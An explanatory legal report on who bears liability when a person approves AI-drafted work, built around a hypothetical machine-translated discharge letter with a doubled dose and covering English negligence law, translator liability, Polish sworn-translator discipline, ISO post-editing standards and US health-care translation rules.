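# Who is liable when a person signs off on AI-generated work: developers, deployers and human reviewers

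## Who can be held liable when a person approves an AI's output

When a person approves a document drafted by an AI system or a decision it recommended, and an error in it harms someone, the parties that might be held liable are usually the developer, the deployer and the reviewer. Liability is the legal responsibility to answer for that harm, usually by paying compensation. The developer is the company that built the AI system or the model underneath it. The deployer is the organisation that put the system to use in its own work, such as a hospital, a court or an insurer. The reviewer is the person who checked the output and approved, corrected or rejected it. A sign-off is an approval recorded under the reviewer's name.

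Doctors, lawyers and officials now sign off on machine-drafted diagnoses, briefs and benefits decisions. Courts, registries and hospitals have long needed a named person to vouch for translations that readers cannot check themselves, and many of those people now vouch for a machine's draft.

### A wrong dose in a translated letter

Suppose an English hospital sends home a patient who reads Polish but little English. The hospital translates her discharge instructions with an AI system bought from a software company. The dose of her blood-thinning drug is one tablet a day in the English text but two in the Polish draft. A freelance translator, whom the hospital pays to check such drafts, approves it. The patient takes the double dose for a week and suffers a serious bleed.

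The developer could have tested the system on medication instructions, built in a check that the numbers in the draft matched those in the source, and warned buyers about the mistakes those tests found. The hospital could have tried the system on its own letters before relying on it, used a fixed set of translated dosage phrases that a pharmacist had approved, and given the translator enough time. The translator could have compared every number with the English. Any one of these precautions might have prevented the error, so each party can point to a precaution that another failed to take.

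### The taskforce's account of English law

One legal system, that of England and Wales, now has a full account of how such a dispute would run. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges, lawyers and academics backed by the Ministry of Justice, published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July 2026. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers harm that nobody intended. Whittaker, who sat on the expert group that supported the drafting, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that it leaves out several fields, including data protection and the issues that arise when public authorities use AI. It will therefore be of little help to a claimant who wants to overturn an AI-drafted benefits decision.

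The statement does not bind any court. However, judges have cited and followed the taskforce's earlier conclusions on cryptocurrency, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the team had described the law as it stands and given no opinion on what it should be. The drafters also concede that English courts do not appear to have applied negligence to an AI failure yet, so the statement is an expert forecast of how they would do so.

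The taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous" and holds that it has no legal personality. An AI system therefore cannot owe duties or pay damages, so every claim must be brought against a person or an organisation.

### Contract

The taskforce expects companies in an AI supply chain to divide liability among themselves mainly by contract. In the example, the hospital has one contract with the developer and another with the translator. Either contract might set a standard of performance. DAC Beachcroft point out that a term could name the AI system to be used or fix an accuracy threshold. Either contract might also cap one side's liability or include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other side's losses.

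The patient is not a party to either contract, and a National Health Service (NHS) patient has no contract with the hospital either. English statute also prevents a business from excluding liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, although two businesses may agree that one will reimburse the other. The contracts therefore affect who ultimately pays the compensation more than whether the patient receives it.

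Bargaining power strongly affects who bears liability. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both Houses of Parliament, says large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot risks. A contract that does not mention liability can have the same effect. According to NHS Midlands and Lancashire CSU's *AI in UK Healthcare*, the risk falls by default on the healthcare provider if procurement terms do not cover liability for harm.

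### Negligence

If no contract covers the harm, the taskforce expects claimants to rely on negligence, which is liability for failing to take the care a reasonable person in that role would take. A claimant has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her to suffer a foreseeable kind of damage.

The hospital's duty of care is the easiest to establish. *Darnley v Croydon Health Services* (2018), a UK Supreme Court case, concerned misleading information given to a patient. In *Whose duty of care?*, Foster takes the case to mean that an NHS trust must use reasonable care not to provide misleading information that may foreseeably cause physical injury. A doubled dose fits that description. The translator's duty to a patient who never hired them depends on rules specific to translation.

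A developer's liability depends on what it built. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's summary of the statement, gives the taskforce's example of a company that makes a tool for reading medical scans. The company may owe the patient a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make errors, that radiologists would find them hard to detect, and that they would cause harm. An error such as a wrong number in a fluent Polish sentence could meet the same test. But the taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses that it could not foresee or that others had not tested enough. Translation is among the most obvious uses of a language model, so in this example the lack of testing would help the underlying model's developer more than a claim that it could not foresee the use.

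Courts decide whether a professional has breached their duty of care by applying the *Bolam* test, named after a 1957 case. A professional is not negligent if a responsible body of opinion in the profession would support what they did, provided that the opinion withstands logical analysis. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce applies the test to AI as to any other tool, and describes the required care as "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific" (quoted in Clyde & Co, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, 2026). It regards failing to oversee the system's outputs as likely to be negligent. Mandagere's *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) lists other failings that the drafters name for lawyers: using a system without due diligence or sufficient testing, not understanding it, hiding its use from the client, and entering confidential material into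 it.

How much checking is enough remains a matter for expert evidence about each profession. In *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026), Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior judge who chairs the taskforce, expressed doubts about how well checking will hold up. He predicted that a judge faced with 1,000 machine-drafted decisions would "inevitably" come to approve them under economic and time pressure. If a whole profession checks that quickly, a defendant may find colleagues willing to testify that a quick look was normal practice. The court would then have to decide whether that practice withstands logical analysis.

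A professional can also be negligent for not using AI. Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports these examples from the taskforce: a radiologist who does not use an affordable and highly effective tumour detector, an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud across a very large set of similar transactions, and a solicitor who never suggests an AI tool for reviewing a large number of documents. By the same reasoning, a translator who approved the Polish letter without running an automatic comparison of the numbers might be at fault for that alone, once competent translators routinely do so.

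*Causation.* The ordinary test is whether the harm would have happened but for the breach. In the example, both the developer's error and the translator's oversight can meet this test, since the patient would have been safe if the draft had been right or if the translator had corrected it. The test also gives a careless reviewer a defence. A claim against a translator who never opened the file fails if a careful translator would probably have missed the error too.

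Developers can argue that the translator's approval came between their mistake and the injury. This argument goes back to *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the foundation of the modern law of negligence, in which Lord Atkin said that a manufacturer owes a duty of care when its goods reach the consumer with no reasonable possibility of inspection on the way. A human sign-off resembles such an inspection, but the taskforce's scan-reading example extends the developer's duty to errors that reviewers find hard to detect. On that view, a sign-off protects the developer from liability only for mistakes that a reviewer could realistically catch.

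Proof may be difficult when nobody can say why the system wrote "two". If the difficulty arises because the defendant failed to keep records, courts can view the claimant's evidence generously. Mandagere reports that the drafters would apply this to a professional who should have noted why they trusted an output. Experts might also run the same letter through the system again to see how often the error recurs. Several parties may each have breached a duty, with no single breach necessary or sufficient for the harm. In that case, the taskforce sees no reason why a court could not accept proof that a breach "materially contributed to the damage". Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains this rule.

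A negligence claim requires damage, and a bleed is plainly damage. If a pharmacist had noticed the doubled dose before the patient took any, the patient would have had no claim in negligence, even though all three parties would have been just as careless.

A gap remains when everyone acted reasonably but the output was still wrong. Clyde & Co expect a claim against a clinician to fail in that case, because reasonable reliance on a tool is not a breach. Lavy acknowledges that consultation responses raised this "liability gap", but answers that in real disputes someone has usually decided to deploy the system, and that this decision can be examined for fault.

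### Liability for another's fault, or without fault

An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that its employees commit in their work. If a nurse employed by the hospital had carelessly approved the translation, the hospital would be liable for the nurse's negligence. The hospital is not vicariously liable for the AI system, because the system is not a person and commits no wrongs. Vicarious liability also does not normally cover a genuinely independent contractor, such as the freelance translator.

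The holder of a non-delegable duty stays liable even when it has engaged someone else to perform the duty, and hospitals owe such a duty to their patients. The taskforce added this subject only in its final version, where it concludes that an NHS trust cannot escape liability for a faulty AI diagnostic tool by blaming the developer, even if the trust took all reasonable steps. According to Mandagere, this is because diagnosis is integral to the care the trust has taken on. Whether translating discharge instructions is equally integral is untested, but the analogy looks strong because a patient who cannot read her instructions cannot carry on her treatment at home.

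Strict product liability does not require proof of carelessness. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a producer is liable for injury caused by a defective product. The taskforce thinks the Act will rarely apply to AI, because pure software is unlikely to count as "goods". A scanner with built-in AI may fall under the Act, but the hospital's online translation service probably does not. This could change, as the Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) include the question of whether "product" should cover software. The Commission's *Product liability* consultation runs until 14 January 2027. The European Union has already extended its Product Liability Directive to software.

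### How several wrongdoers share one loss

Suppose a court finds the developer, the hospital and the translator all liable and values the patient's injury at £200,000. Under joint and several liability, she may recover the whole sum from any one of them, and she will probably choose the hospital, which can pay. The hospital may then claim contribution from the others under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, in shares the court thinks just. If the court put half the responsibility on the developer, 30% on the hospital and 20% on the translator, the hospital could claim £100,000 from the developer and £40,000 from the translator. If the translator had no savings or insurance, the defendants who could pay would cover the shortfall, and the patient would still have her £200,000. Many American states have limited this rule, so that some defendants pay only their own share.

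The hospital can claim contribution only from a party that is itself liable to the patient for the same damage. If the developer owed her no duty and its software is not a product under the 1987 Act, a hospital liable under its non-delegable duty has to rely on whatever indemnity it negotiated when it bought the system.

The patient's own fault can reduce her damages, for example if she noticed that the letter conflicted with the label on the box, which said one tablet a day, but followed the letter anyway. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that contributory negligence "can reduce but not extinguish liability for harm". The taskforce expects the defence to matter more against commercial users, such as those who ignore warnings or fail to step in when errors first appear. A patient who trusted a hospital letter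 would probably lose little of her damages.

### Compensation and punishment

Civil liability compensates people who have suffered harm, but the same approval can have other consequences even if nobody is harmed. A professional body may suspend a translator for careless certification even if the pharmacist caught the mistake in time. A court may penalise a lawyer who files citations invented by a chatbot, even if the other side spotted them at once. Vos considers that lawyers who let false material go out under their names deserve "all the opprobrium and professional sanctions" that follow. A regulator may fine a company for breaking safety rules, but the patient receives none of the money. The EU's AI Act is regulation of this kind and does not address liability in private law. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026) reported that the taskforce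 drew this distinction when it opened its consultation.

Professional rules still matter in a civil claim because courts consult them when deciding what a reasonable professional would have done. If a translators' association told its members to check every number in a machine's draft against the source, the patient's lawyers would cite that guidance in court.

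## How translation law assigns fault for errors

A translator whose error causes a loss may be liable for breach of contract, negligence, or both. Normally only the client can sue on the contract, but a negligence claim is also open to people who never dealt with the translator, such as the patient who took a double dose because of the Polish letter. *Caveat Translator* (Byrne, 2007) explains both kinds of claim to working translators, and bases much of its account on a 1999 article by Michael Ansaldi, an American law professor and translator.

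### Duties to clients and readers

A client who sues for breach of contract must show that the translation fell short of what the translator promised. If the contract sets no standard, the translator must still work with the skill that translators ordinarily have. A translator who claims special expertise must meet a higher standard. Byrne suggests that a court would probably excuse a general translator for errors in a highly specialised engineering text, unless the translator had claimed expertise in engineering.

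Legal systems differ on whether the client has to prove that the translator was careless. In an English negligence claim, the claimant has to prove it. Cichon explains in *Odpowiedzialnosc prawna tlumaczy* that under article 471 of the Polish Civil Code, a translator who delivers defective work has to compensate the client for the damage unless the translator can show due care.

The crucial question in negligence is whether the translator owed the claimant a duty of care at all. Byrne takes the answer from *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), in which an investor sued a firm of auditors after relying on a company's accounts. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided that the auditors owed the investor no duty. They had prepared the accounts so that shareholders could supervise the company, not to help anyone decide whether to buy its shares. Translators resemble auditors,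 Byrne argues, because both provide information for others to use. On this reading of the case, a provider of information owes a duty of care when four conditions hold:

- the information serves a particular purpose;
- the client made that purpose known when commissioning the work;
- the provider knows that the information will go to the recipient for that purpose;
- the provider knows that the recipient will probably rely on it without checking it independently.

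The hospital's discharge letter meets all four. Its purpose and reader are obvious from the text, and the patient cannot check the Polish against English she barely understands. Her position is also better than an investor's, because English courts find a duty of care more readily when carelessness causes bodily injury than when it causes only financial loss.

The same conditions exclude many people whom a mistranslation harms. Byrne describes a news report about the American bank Continental Illinois in which a Japanese translator turned a "rumour" of a takeover into a "disclosure". Depositors withdrew their money, and the US government spent more than $8 billion to rescue the bank, which was already in difficulty. Continental Illinois had neither commissioned the translation nor relied on it, so it would have struggled to show that the translator owed it a duty.

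A translator cannot escape the duty by not asking what a text is for. If competent translators normally ask, failing to ask is a lapse. But a client who uses the translation for a different purpose weakens its claim. For example, a company that orders a rough version for its engineers and then prints it in a safety manual would find it hard to blame the translator.

Byrne argues that translators do more than pass on what an author wrote, drawing on an argument Mary Mowat made about librarians. A librarian who hands over an existing report is an intermediary, but one who writes a new report from the material adds intellectual work and becomes a producer of information, with more responsibility for its accuracy. Translators are producers in this sense. Replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent does not give a usable text, so they have to choose between meanings, and a choice can introduce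 an error that the source did not contain. The official English translator of the Warsaw Convention, a 1929 treaty on airlines' liability, wrote "wounding" for the French *blessures*, which can also mean injuries in general. Lawyers were still arguing over the wording some seventy years later.

This argument does not make translators responsible for the author's mistakes. If the English letter had wrongly said two tablets and the translator had kept "two" in the Polish, the error would have been the hospital's.

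### Careful methods and exclusion clauses

An error does not by itself prove negligence. Translators sell a service, so courts are likely to judge them on how they worked as well as on the result. Ansaldi thought a translator who could show a careful process might receive some leniency for any remaining errors. He advised translators to keep records of how they handled difficult passages.

He made an exception for routine work that takes no special skill or judgement, where a translator could be liable even after following every procedure. Copying a number into another language is among the most routine tasks in translation, so the translator of the discharge letter could expect little leniency. An English court might well reach the same result without a special rule, by inferring from the doubled dose that nobody had compared the two texts properly.

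Translators and agencies also try to limit their liability by contract. Such terms cannot defeat the patient's claim for her injury. For other losses, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 generally requires a clause in an agency's standard terms to be reasonable. Ansaldi recommended a term that limits the client to a refund, which rules out claims for consequential losses such as the cost of reprinting a brochure. Printing a company brochure can easily cost ten times as much as translating it, according to tcworld, a magazine for technical communicators.

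The magazine reports that many agencies go further and exclude all liability, cap it at the value of the order or give clients only five days to claim. Its view is that EU liability directives make such terms obsolete. That is sound when a mistranslated manual injures a consumer, but too sweeping for a contract between two companies, because the EU's directive on unfair contract terms protects only consumers.

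Ansaldi also suggested borrowing a formula from accountants, who state that they followed accepted procedures but do not guarantee that the accounts are correct. In the United States, where anyone may certify a translation, those who do so already make a similarly limited promise. In a 2016 article for the American Translators Association, Martin Cross explains that they declare only that they honestly believe the translation to be faithful, and warns clients that this does not guarantee accuracy. He advises clients to have one or two other translators review important work.

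### Why rulings against translators are rare

Ansaldi searched ten years of American federal and state rulings and found none that held a translator liable for a poor translation. Searches of 20 years of legal journals turned up no article on the subject either, and Byrne's searches had similar results. Neither author searched exhaustively, and disputes settled privately leave no ruling. Still, if clients or readers had often sued translators and won, some trace of it should have turned up.

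One likely reason is that injured people can more easily claim against someone other than the translator. In 1996, a bread-making machine sold in Germany overheated and gave off poisonous smoke. The English manual described steam as normal, but the German translator had written *Rauch* (smoke) instead of *Dampf* (steam), so users who had read the manual let the smoke fill the room. The regional health and safety institute in Düsseldorf investigated and blamed the translation. The manufacturer compensated the users and recalled the machine, and Byrne found no litigation against the translator.

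A claim against the translator would have had a fair chance, because any bilingual dictionary distinguishes smoke from steam and most people would have unplugged a smoking machine without the false reassurance. But the users did not need to prove any of this, because European rules treat the manual as part of the product, and a translation that makes a machine unsafe to use can make the machine defective. The users could claim against the manufacturer without finding out who had chosen the wrong word. The manufacturer could then have claimed against the translator, and Byrne thinks the two may have settled privately. The fault in the machine may also have drawn attention away from the manual.

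Causation can be impossible to establish. After a gas explosion killed 33 people in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in 1996, American investigators could not determine whether the Spanish training materials accurately conveyed the English instructions on detecting leaks. The gas company told its workers to read the procedures but did not test them on the contents, so the workers might have learned the wrong thing from a bad translation or might never have read it.

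Clients who cannot read a translation may not discover an error until it has caused harm, and by then it may be unclear whose job it was to check. In the 2000 US elections, New York's Chinese ballot papers reversed the labels "Democratic" and "Republican". The company that supplied the translations said that the city's Elections Board was responsible for quality control. The Board was unable to do it because its Asian staff, according to a newspaper report that Byrne cites, consisted of "one gentleman who speaks some Chinese and a couple of Koreans". Byrne adds that a layout mistake before printing could explain the reversed labels, which would clear the translator. In either case, a competent Chinese reader who looked at the final proofs would have caught the mistake.

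Clients sometimes blame translators who may have done nothing wrong. In 2002, a nominee for prime minister of South Korea blamed a translation error when her CV listed a doctorate from Princeton University, though her degree came from Princeton Theological Seminary. Byrne finds it hard to believe that a professional translator would make such an elementary mistake, and notes that archived copies of the source and the translation could prove a translator's innocence.

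A later dispute in Poland ended in a judgment, though over an unpaid fee. *Courting disaster* (2021), a translator's blog post, recounts the case. A company hired an agency to translate a technical text on computing into English. The agency gave the job to a student with no translation experience, whom the company had approved after seeing a sample of his writing. He admitted running the text through Google Translate and editing the output too little or not at all. The company asked for corrections, but was still dissatisfied and paid a professional to redo the translation. The agency sued for its fee, but the court rejected the claim and ordered the agency to pay legal costs.

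The court held that the agency had a legal duty to supervise the quality of the translation, even though the company had approved the translator. Slator's *Poland Machine Translation Ruling* dates the decision to the summer of 2020 and reports that Wojciech Woloszyk, an expert witness in the case, knew of no earlier Polish judgment on an agency's liability for supervision that involved a free machine translation tool. The case suggests that claims for damages are also scarce because a client who notices bad work in time can refuse to pay and leave the agency to decide whether to sue.

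### Sworn translators in Poland

A sworn translator, whom the state authorises to certify translations for official use, can be punished for an error that harmed nobody. Officials who cannot read the original rely on the certificate when they register a marriage or decide a case. *Uwagi do funkcjonowania modelu odpowiedzialności zawodowej tłumaczy przysięgłych w Polsce* (Gugała, 2026) compares the legal effects of certified translations to those of notarial deeds.

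Poland had about 9,579 sworn translators in September 2024, according to Koźbiał and Nikitina (2024), in *Regulation of the Profession of Sworn (Legal) Translators and Interpreters in Poland*. Candidates need a university degree and must pass a state examination that includes four hours of written translation, then an oral test. They then swear before the Minister of Justice to work diligently and impartially. Each may use a round seal and must keep a register of their work. Every certified translation carries its entry number from that register, so an official can trace it to one person.

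Sworn translators may not refuse a request from a court or the police in legal proceedings without an especially important reason. They may also check and certify other people's translations, so the owner of the seal did not always write the text. Anyone acting as a translator who presents a false translation as evidence in legal proceedings faces one to ten years in prison.

The nine-member Commission for Professional Accountability of Sworn Translators deals with lesser failings. The Minister of Justice chooses four members, translators' associations put forward four, and the labour minister chooses one. The Commission can admonish, reprimand or fine a translator, suspend them for between three months and a year, or remove their right to practise. A translator who loses that right must wait at least two years and pass the examination again. A dissatisfied client may ask the Minister of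 Justice or a provincial governor to bring a case, but cannot bring one directly.

### The disciplinary record

*What Are Sworn Translators Punished For?* (Kubacki and Gościński, 2015) compiles the Commission's record from October 2005 to December 2014. *Biuletyn Polskiego Towarzystwa Tłumaczy Przysięgłych i Specjalistycznych TEPIS* (2025), the bulletin of a Polish translators' society, gives figures for 2022 and 2023.

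| | October 2005 to December 2014 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New applications | 412 | 41 | 45 |
| From the Minister of Justice | 293 | 3 | 12 |
| From provincial governors | 119 | 38 | 33 |
| Penalties | 307 | 25 | 42 |
| Admonitions | 151 | 4 | 14 |
| Reprimands | 124 | 17 | 22 |
| Fines | not yet a penalty | 3 | 4 |
| Suspensions | 29 | 1 | 1 |
| Removals | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Acquittals | 63 | 6 | 2 |

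The Commission usually punished the translators whose cases it heard but rarely stopped them from working. Nine in ten penalties in the first period were admonitions or reprimands. These go on the translator's entry in the minister's list and lapse after two or three years.

Failing to work with particular diligence and impartiality was the most common charge in that period, with 223 cases. Another 58 cases concerned badly kept registers. The rest included refusing work for the authorities, using an incorrect seal and charging public bodies the wrong fee.

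The most serious translation errors changed the meaning of a document. One translator from German dropped the word "not" and told a judge that a convicted person was in prison when he was not. Another described a part-time university course as full-time, which exposed the client to financial loss. In a bank document, "overdraft limit" became "limit overdrawn", which could have led the bank to refuse a loan. A Ukrainian translator reused an old file as a template but forgot to change anything in it, so the client received a translation of someone else's document.

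The Commission also objected to skipped lines and miscopied numbers, such as 5257 for 3257. A single wrong digit did not automatically bring a penalty, because members considered the number of errors and their consequences. But they expected sworn translators to work in a way that prevents copying errors.

Some translators broke the duty of impartiality. One translator from Hebrew received an admonition for spelling the same surname two ways in one record because it suited the client, and for relying on the client's explanation without adequate supporting documents.

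A second person comparing the translation with its source would easily have noticed many of these errors. Kubacki and Gościński explain that sworn translators seldom have this check because they usually work alone and under time pressure, at rates too low to pay for a proofreader. The Commission takes these conditions into account when it judges minor flaws of language and style, but it has punished translators whose work contained very many such flaws.

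The later cases probably have less to do with the quality of translations. Governors brought 29% of applications in the first period and 83% in 2022 and 2023. They inspect translators' registers and the fees charged to public bodies, according to the summary for the first half of 2026 in gov.pl's *Kontrole działalności tłumaczy przysięgłych*. The governor's office in Pomerania, which brought more cases than any other in 2022 and 2023, found irregularities in 104 inspections in 2025 and none in 14, according to figures on gov.pl. That year it asked the Commission to punish 12 translators, all for repeatedly failing to collect inspection notices. The society's bulletin does not break the 2022 and 2023 cases down by charge, but if other governors' cases resemble these, we can learn little about translation errors from recent penalties.

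### The minister as accuser

Gugała, a sworn translator and lawyer who has represented translators before the Commission, argues that it is not impartial. The Minister of Justice appoints its members, can start cases and can appeal acquittals. Members have no fixed term, so the minister can replace them at any time, even during a case. Some members are officials in the minister's own department, who rule on charges their superior has brought. By contrast, disciplinary judges for Polish advocates, doctors and architects serve four-year terms.

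He also objects that the Commission hears cases in panels of five. The law requires at least half the members to be present for a vote, but in his view it does not let anyone select five of the nine in advance. Officials make up most of these panels, he says, which leaves translators with little influence. He proposes fixed terms and a ban on ministry employees judging the minister's cases. He eventually wants sworn translators to have a self-governing professional body, as notaries do.

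His concern about tenure has some support. *10 lat działalności Komisji Odpowiedzialności Zawodowej Tłumaczy Przysięgłych przy Ministrze Sprawiedliwości* (Kubacki and Gościński, 2017), a longer Polish version of their study, notes that the Commission's membership changed eight times in ten years, although the associations' members stayed the same. That does not prove that any minister removed a member over a verdict.

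The Commission did not approve every charge. Between 2005 and 2014, it acquitted 17% of the translators whose cases ended in a penalty or an acquittal. Translators lodged 12 appeals in that period, and the courts upheld only three penalties, with the appeals from 2014 still undecided. These appeals are a poor basis for judging all 307 penalties, because they are few and the translators with the best grounds were probably the most likely to appeal. The minister's role as accuser has also shrunk, to 15 of the 86 new cases in 2022 and 2023, though governors also represent the central government.

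### Whether the duty makes translators careful

Kubacki and Gościński conclude that the Commission's mere presence leads sworn translators to ensure decent quality, but they did not test this claim, and Kubacki was a member of the Commission. Their figures do show that the Polish state enforces a personal duty of care whether or not anyone has suffered a loss, and that translators who had sworn an oath and risked their licence still left out a "not" or sent out the wrong document.

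No one knows how often this happens. The Commission learns of an error only if someone notices it and persuades the minister or a governor to act, and many people who rely on a certified translation cannot read the original. There were 45 new cases in 2023 and roughly 9,600 sworn translators, so fewer than one in 200 faced a new case that year. The rate could be low because sworn translators are careful, or because most of their errors go unnoticed.

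Even proof that certified translations contain fewer errors than others would not show that signing reduces errors, because the state examination excludes weak candidates before they sign anything. Italy requires an oath but has no national examination. Koźbiał and Nikitina explain that an Italian translator swears before a court official that the translation is faithful, and risks criminal liability for a false declaration. The official checks the binding and stamp duty but does not assess the translation. Some courts restrict who may take the oath. In Milan, for instance, a translator must be on the court's list of experts, register with the local chamber of commerce or belong to a professional association.

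A better test would have the same people translate similar documents but certify only some of them. Independent revisers would then count the errors without knowing which translations were certified. If the certified ones were more accurate, the examination could not explain the difference, because the same people produced both.

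## Who answers when a translator reviews a machine's draft

A sworn translator usually works alone, but an agency can pay a second person to look for mistakes. Agencies that follow ISO 17100, an international standard for translation services, must do this. The translator first checks their own work. The second person, called a reviser, then compares the translation with its source text. Finally, a project manager confirms that the job meets the client's specifications.

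The International Organization for Standardization has a separate standard, ISO 18587, for post-editing, which means correcting a translation that a machine has produced. ISO (2017) divides the work into these steps:

1. The translation provider decides whether the text is suitable for machine translation and post-editing, and consults the client where appropriate. The answer depends on the system, the two languages, the subject and the style.
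2. The system translates the text. The provider may simplify the source first to make it easier for the system to handle.
3. A competent post-editor checks the draft for accuracy, corrects errors and makes the text more readable.
4. A project manager confirms that the result meets the specifications, and the provider delivers it.

The provider can be an agency, an in-house translation department or a freelancer. The standard's requirements apply to full post-editing, which should produce a text comparable to a human translation. Light post-editing is meant only to produce a text that readers can understand, and an annex describes it for guidance.

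ISO 18587, the 2017 standard, has no separate stage for revision by a second person. Under ISO 17100, an error remains only if both the translator and the reviser miss it. Under ISO 18587, the post-editor may be the only person in a position to catch an error in the machine's draft, because a project manager can confirm that a job meets its specifications without comparing the two texts. The freelancer who approved the Polish discharge letter was in this position, since nobody else who read Polish looked at the letter before the patient did.

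### The 2026 redraft

A new version, ISO/DIS 18587:2026, is a draft international standard, so it can still change. The 2017 edition remains the published standard. DIN (2026), the German standards body, collected public comments on the draft from 11 September to 11 November 2026. In *ISO 18587*, an article for the UK's Association of Translation Companies, Crossley had expected the new edition in October 2026.

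The ISO standard's title now refers to "non-human translation output" instead of machine translation, and an annex covers generative AI and large language models. Crossley reported in 2025 that the drafters had dropped this wording because ISO's procedures did not let them change the title and scope of an existing standard, but the wording has since returned.

The 2017 edition already required providers to consider whether a text suits post-editing at all, but dealt with this in a short passage. The draft has a dedicated clause and an annex of about five pages with questions for assessing a text. According to Crossley, the purpose is to help project managers decide. An agency that worked through such questions for a dosage letter would have to consider what a wrong number could do to the reader before it sent anyone the machine's draft to correct.

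For agencies, DIN also lists clauses on responsibility for subcontracted work and on project managers' qualifications. Clients must agree specifications with the provider, and Crossley expects these to determine whether the post-editing is light or full. Post-editors need suitable qualifications and skills, and another clause covers continuing professional development.

In the draft, revision now has its own clause, after the one on post-editing. Crossley explains that the drafters followed the structure of ISO 17100 because both processes should lead to similar quality. If the final text makes revision compulsory, a second person will again have to compare the translation with its source.

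Neither edition assigns tasks to developers. *BS ISO 18587*, a page on the draft from the British standards body BSI, states that the standard does not cover how the translation systems work. The standard therefore helps to divide responsibility between the client, the agency and the post-editor, but offers little guidance on what the company that built the system should have done.

### How a standard affects liability

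An ISO standard is voluntary and does not make anyone liable by itself, but it becomes binding if a contract requires it. An agency that agrees to follow ISO 18587 and then skips the post-editing has broken its contract with the client, even if the machine's draft is good.

In a negligence claim, courts can treat a standard as evidence of reasonable care, as they do professional rules. The patient's lawyers could use the suitability requirement against a hospital that never considered whether dosage instructions were safe to translate by machine, and the post-editing requirements against a translator who read the Polish without comparing it with the English. A court could still excuse someone who used a different but equally safe method, or find a defendant negligent despite full compliance if the standard omitted an obvious precaution.

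Agencies can obtain certification under ISO 18587 to reassure clients. A certificate is evidence that an agency has suitable procedures, but the patient's claim would depend on whether anyone followed them for her letter.

The two levels of post-editing could also matter in court. Light post-editing aims only to make a text comprehensible, and a letter with a doubled dose can still be comprehensible, so a hospital that ordered this service for a dosage letter would have chosen the wrong one. The translator could point to that choice, but would have to explain why they did not object to it.

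### The US rule on machine translation in health care

In the United States, human review of some machine translations is a legal requirement. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes, including against people who know little English. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, section 92.201 of title 45, applies this to translation. A "covered entity", such as a hospital that receives federal money, must have a qualified human translator review a machine translation if any of these conditions holds:

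- the text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access;
- accuracy is essential;
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

An American hospital would clearly have needed a review of the discharge letter. The rule requires the health provider to arrange one. It places no duty on the system's developer or the translator, although a careless translator could still be sued for ordinary negligence.

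A qualified translator must have demonstrated proficiency in both written languages, be able to translate accurately and impartially, and follow professional ethics. *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557*, a letter of 5 December 2024 from the HHS Office for Civil Rights, which oversees the rule, warns providers not to rely on bilingual employees who merely describe themselves as proficient.

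The rule sets no minimum time for the review and does not require the translator to record what they changed. However, the same section requires language services to be accurate. If a hospital's qualified translator approved a translation with the wrong dose, the hospital would have arranged the required review but still given its patient an inaccurate translation. Regulators could therefore argue that the sign-off did not fulfil the hospital's duty.

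The letter allows some flexibility in emergencies. If an ambulance crew must treat someone urgently and has no other language help, it may be reasonable to use machine translation while the provider finds a qualified interpreter. A qualified human translator must then check the translation "as soon as practicable". That check comes too late to stop a patient acting on a wrong instruction, but staff can still correct the misunderstanding. Discharge letters are rarely urgent enough for this exception.

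Nguyen (2026), in *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, notes that the department considered and rejected a request to require human review of every machine translation. She adds that many health documents meet at least one of the three conditions anyway. For documents that meet none of them, the department did not require providers to tell patients that a machine was used, but the December letter advises providers to warn patients that an unreviewed translation may contain errors. The letter is guidance and does not bind the public.

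The review requirement took effect in July 2024, and under the letter, providers had until 5 July 2025 to implement the language provisions fully. Courts have blocked some parts of the wider 2024 rule, but the requirement was still in the Code on 20 July 2026, and Nguyen treated it as current law in May.

According to Nguyen, California's AB 3030 requires a disclaimer on health communications that AI produced and no human reviewed. A provider can avoid the disclaimer by having someone review the text, which is a reason to arrange a review but also a reason to keep it short. AB 1242, a bill pending in May 2026, would exclude AI output without human review from the legal definition of "translation".

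### Choosing a tool and receiving its output

In *How can we manage the risks and liabilities associated with legal translation* (2023), legal scholar Panezi and legal translator O'Shea argue that a translator's liability should depend on who decided to use the machine. A translator who chooses a machine translation tool exercises professional judgement and would typically bear the risks. A translator whom an agency asks to correct a machine's output has less control, especially over which system produced it, so they conclude that the law should not treat the two in the same way.

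The ISO standard gives this distinction some support. A freelancer who sells translations directly to a client is the provider, and so has to decide whether the text suits machine translation. If an agency makes that decision and sends the freelancer a draft, the freelancer is only the post-editor. The translator who chose the tool can therefore be at fault for misjudging whether the text was suitable, as well as for poor editing.

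English negligence law could already distinguish translators who choose the AI system from those who are given its draft, because the care it requires depends on the situation. A translator who picked a system that handles medical Polish badly, or who pasted a patient's records into a free website, could be liable for that choice. A translator who received the draft from the hospital made neither decision. But both should have checked the number of tablets against the English letter, so having been given the draft would be a weak defence to the patient's claim.

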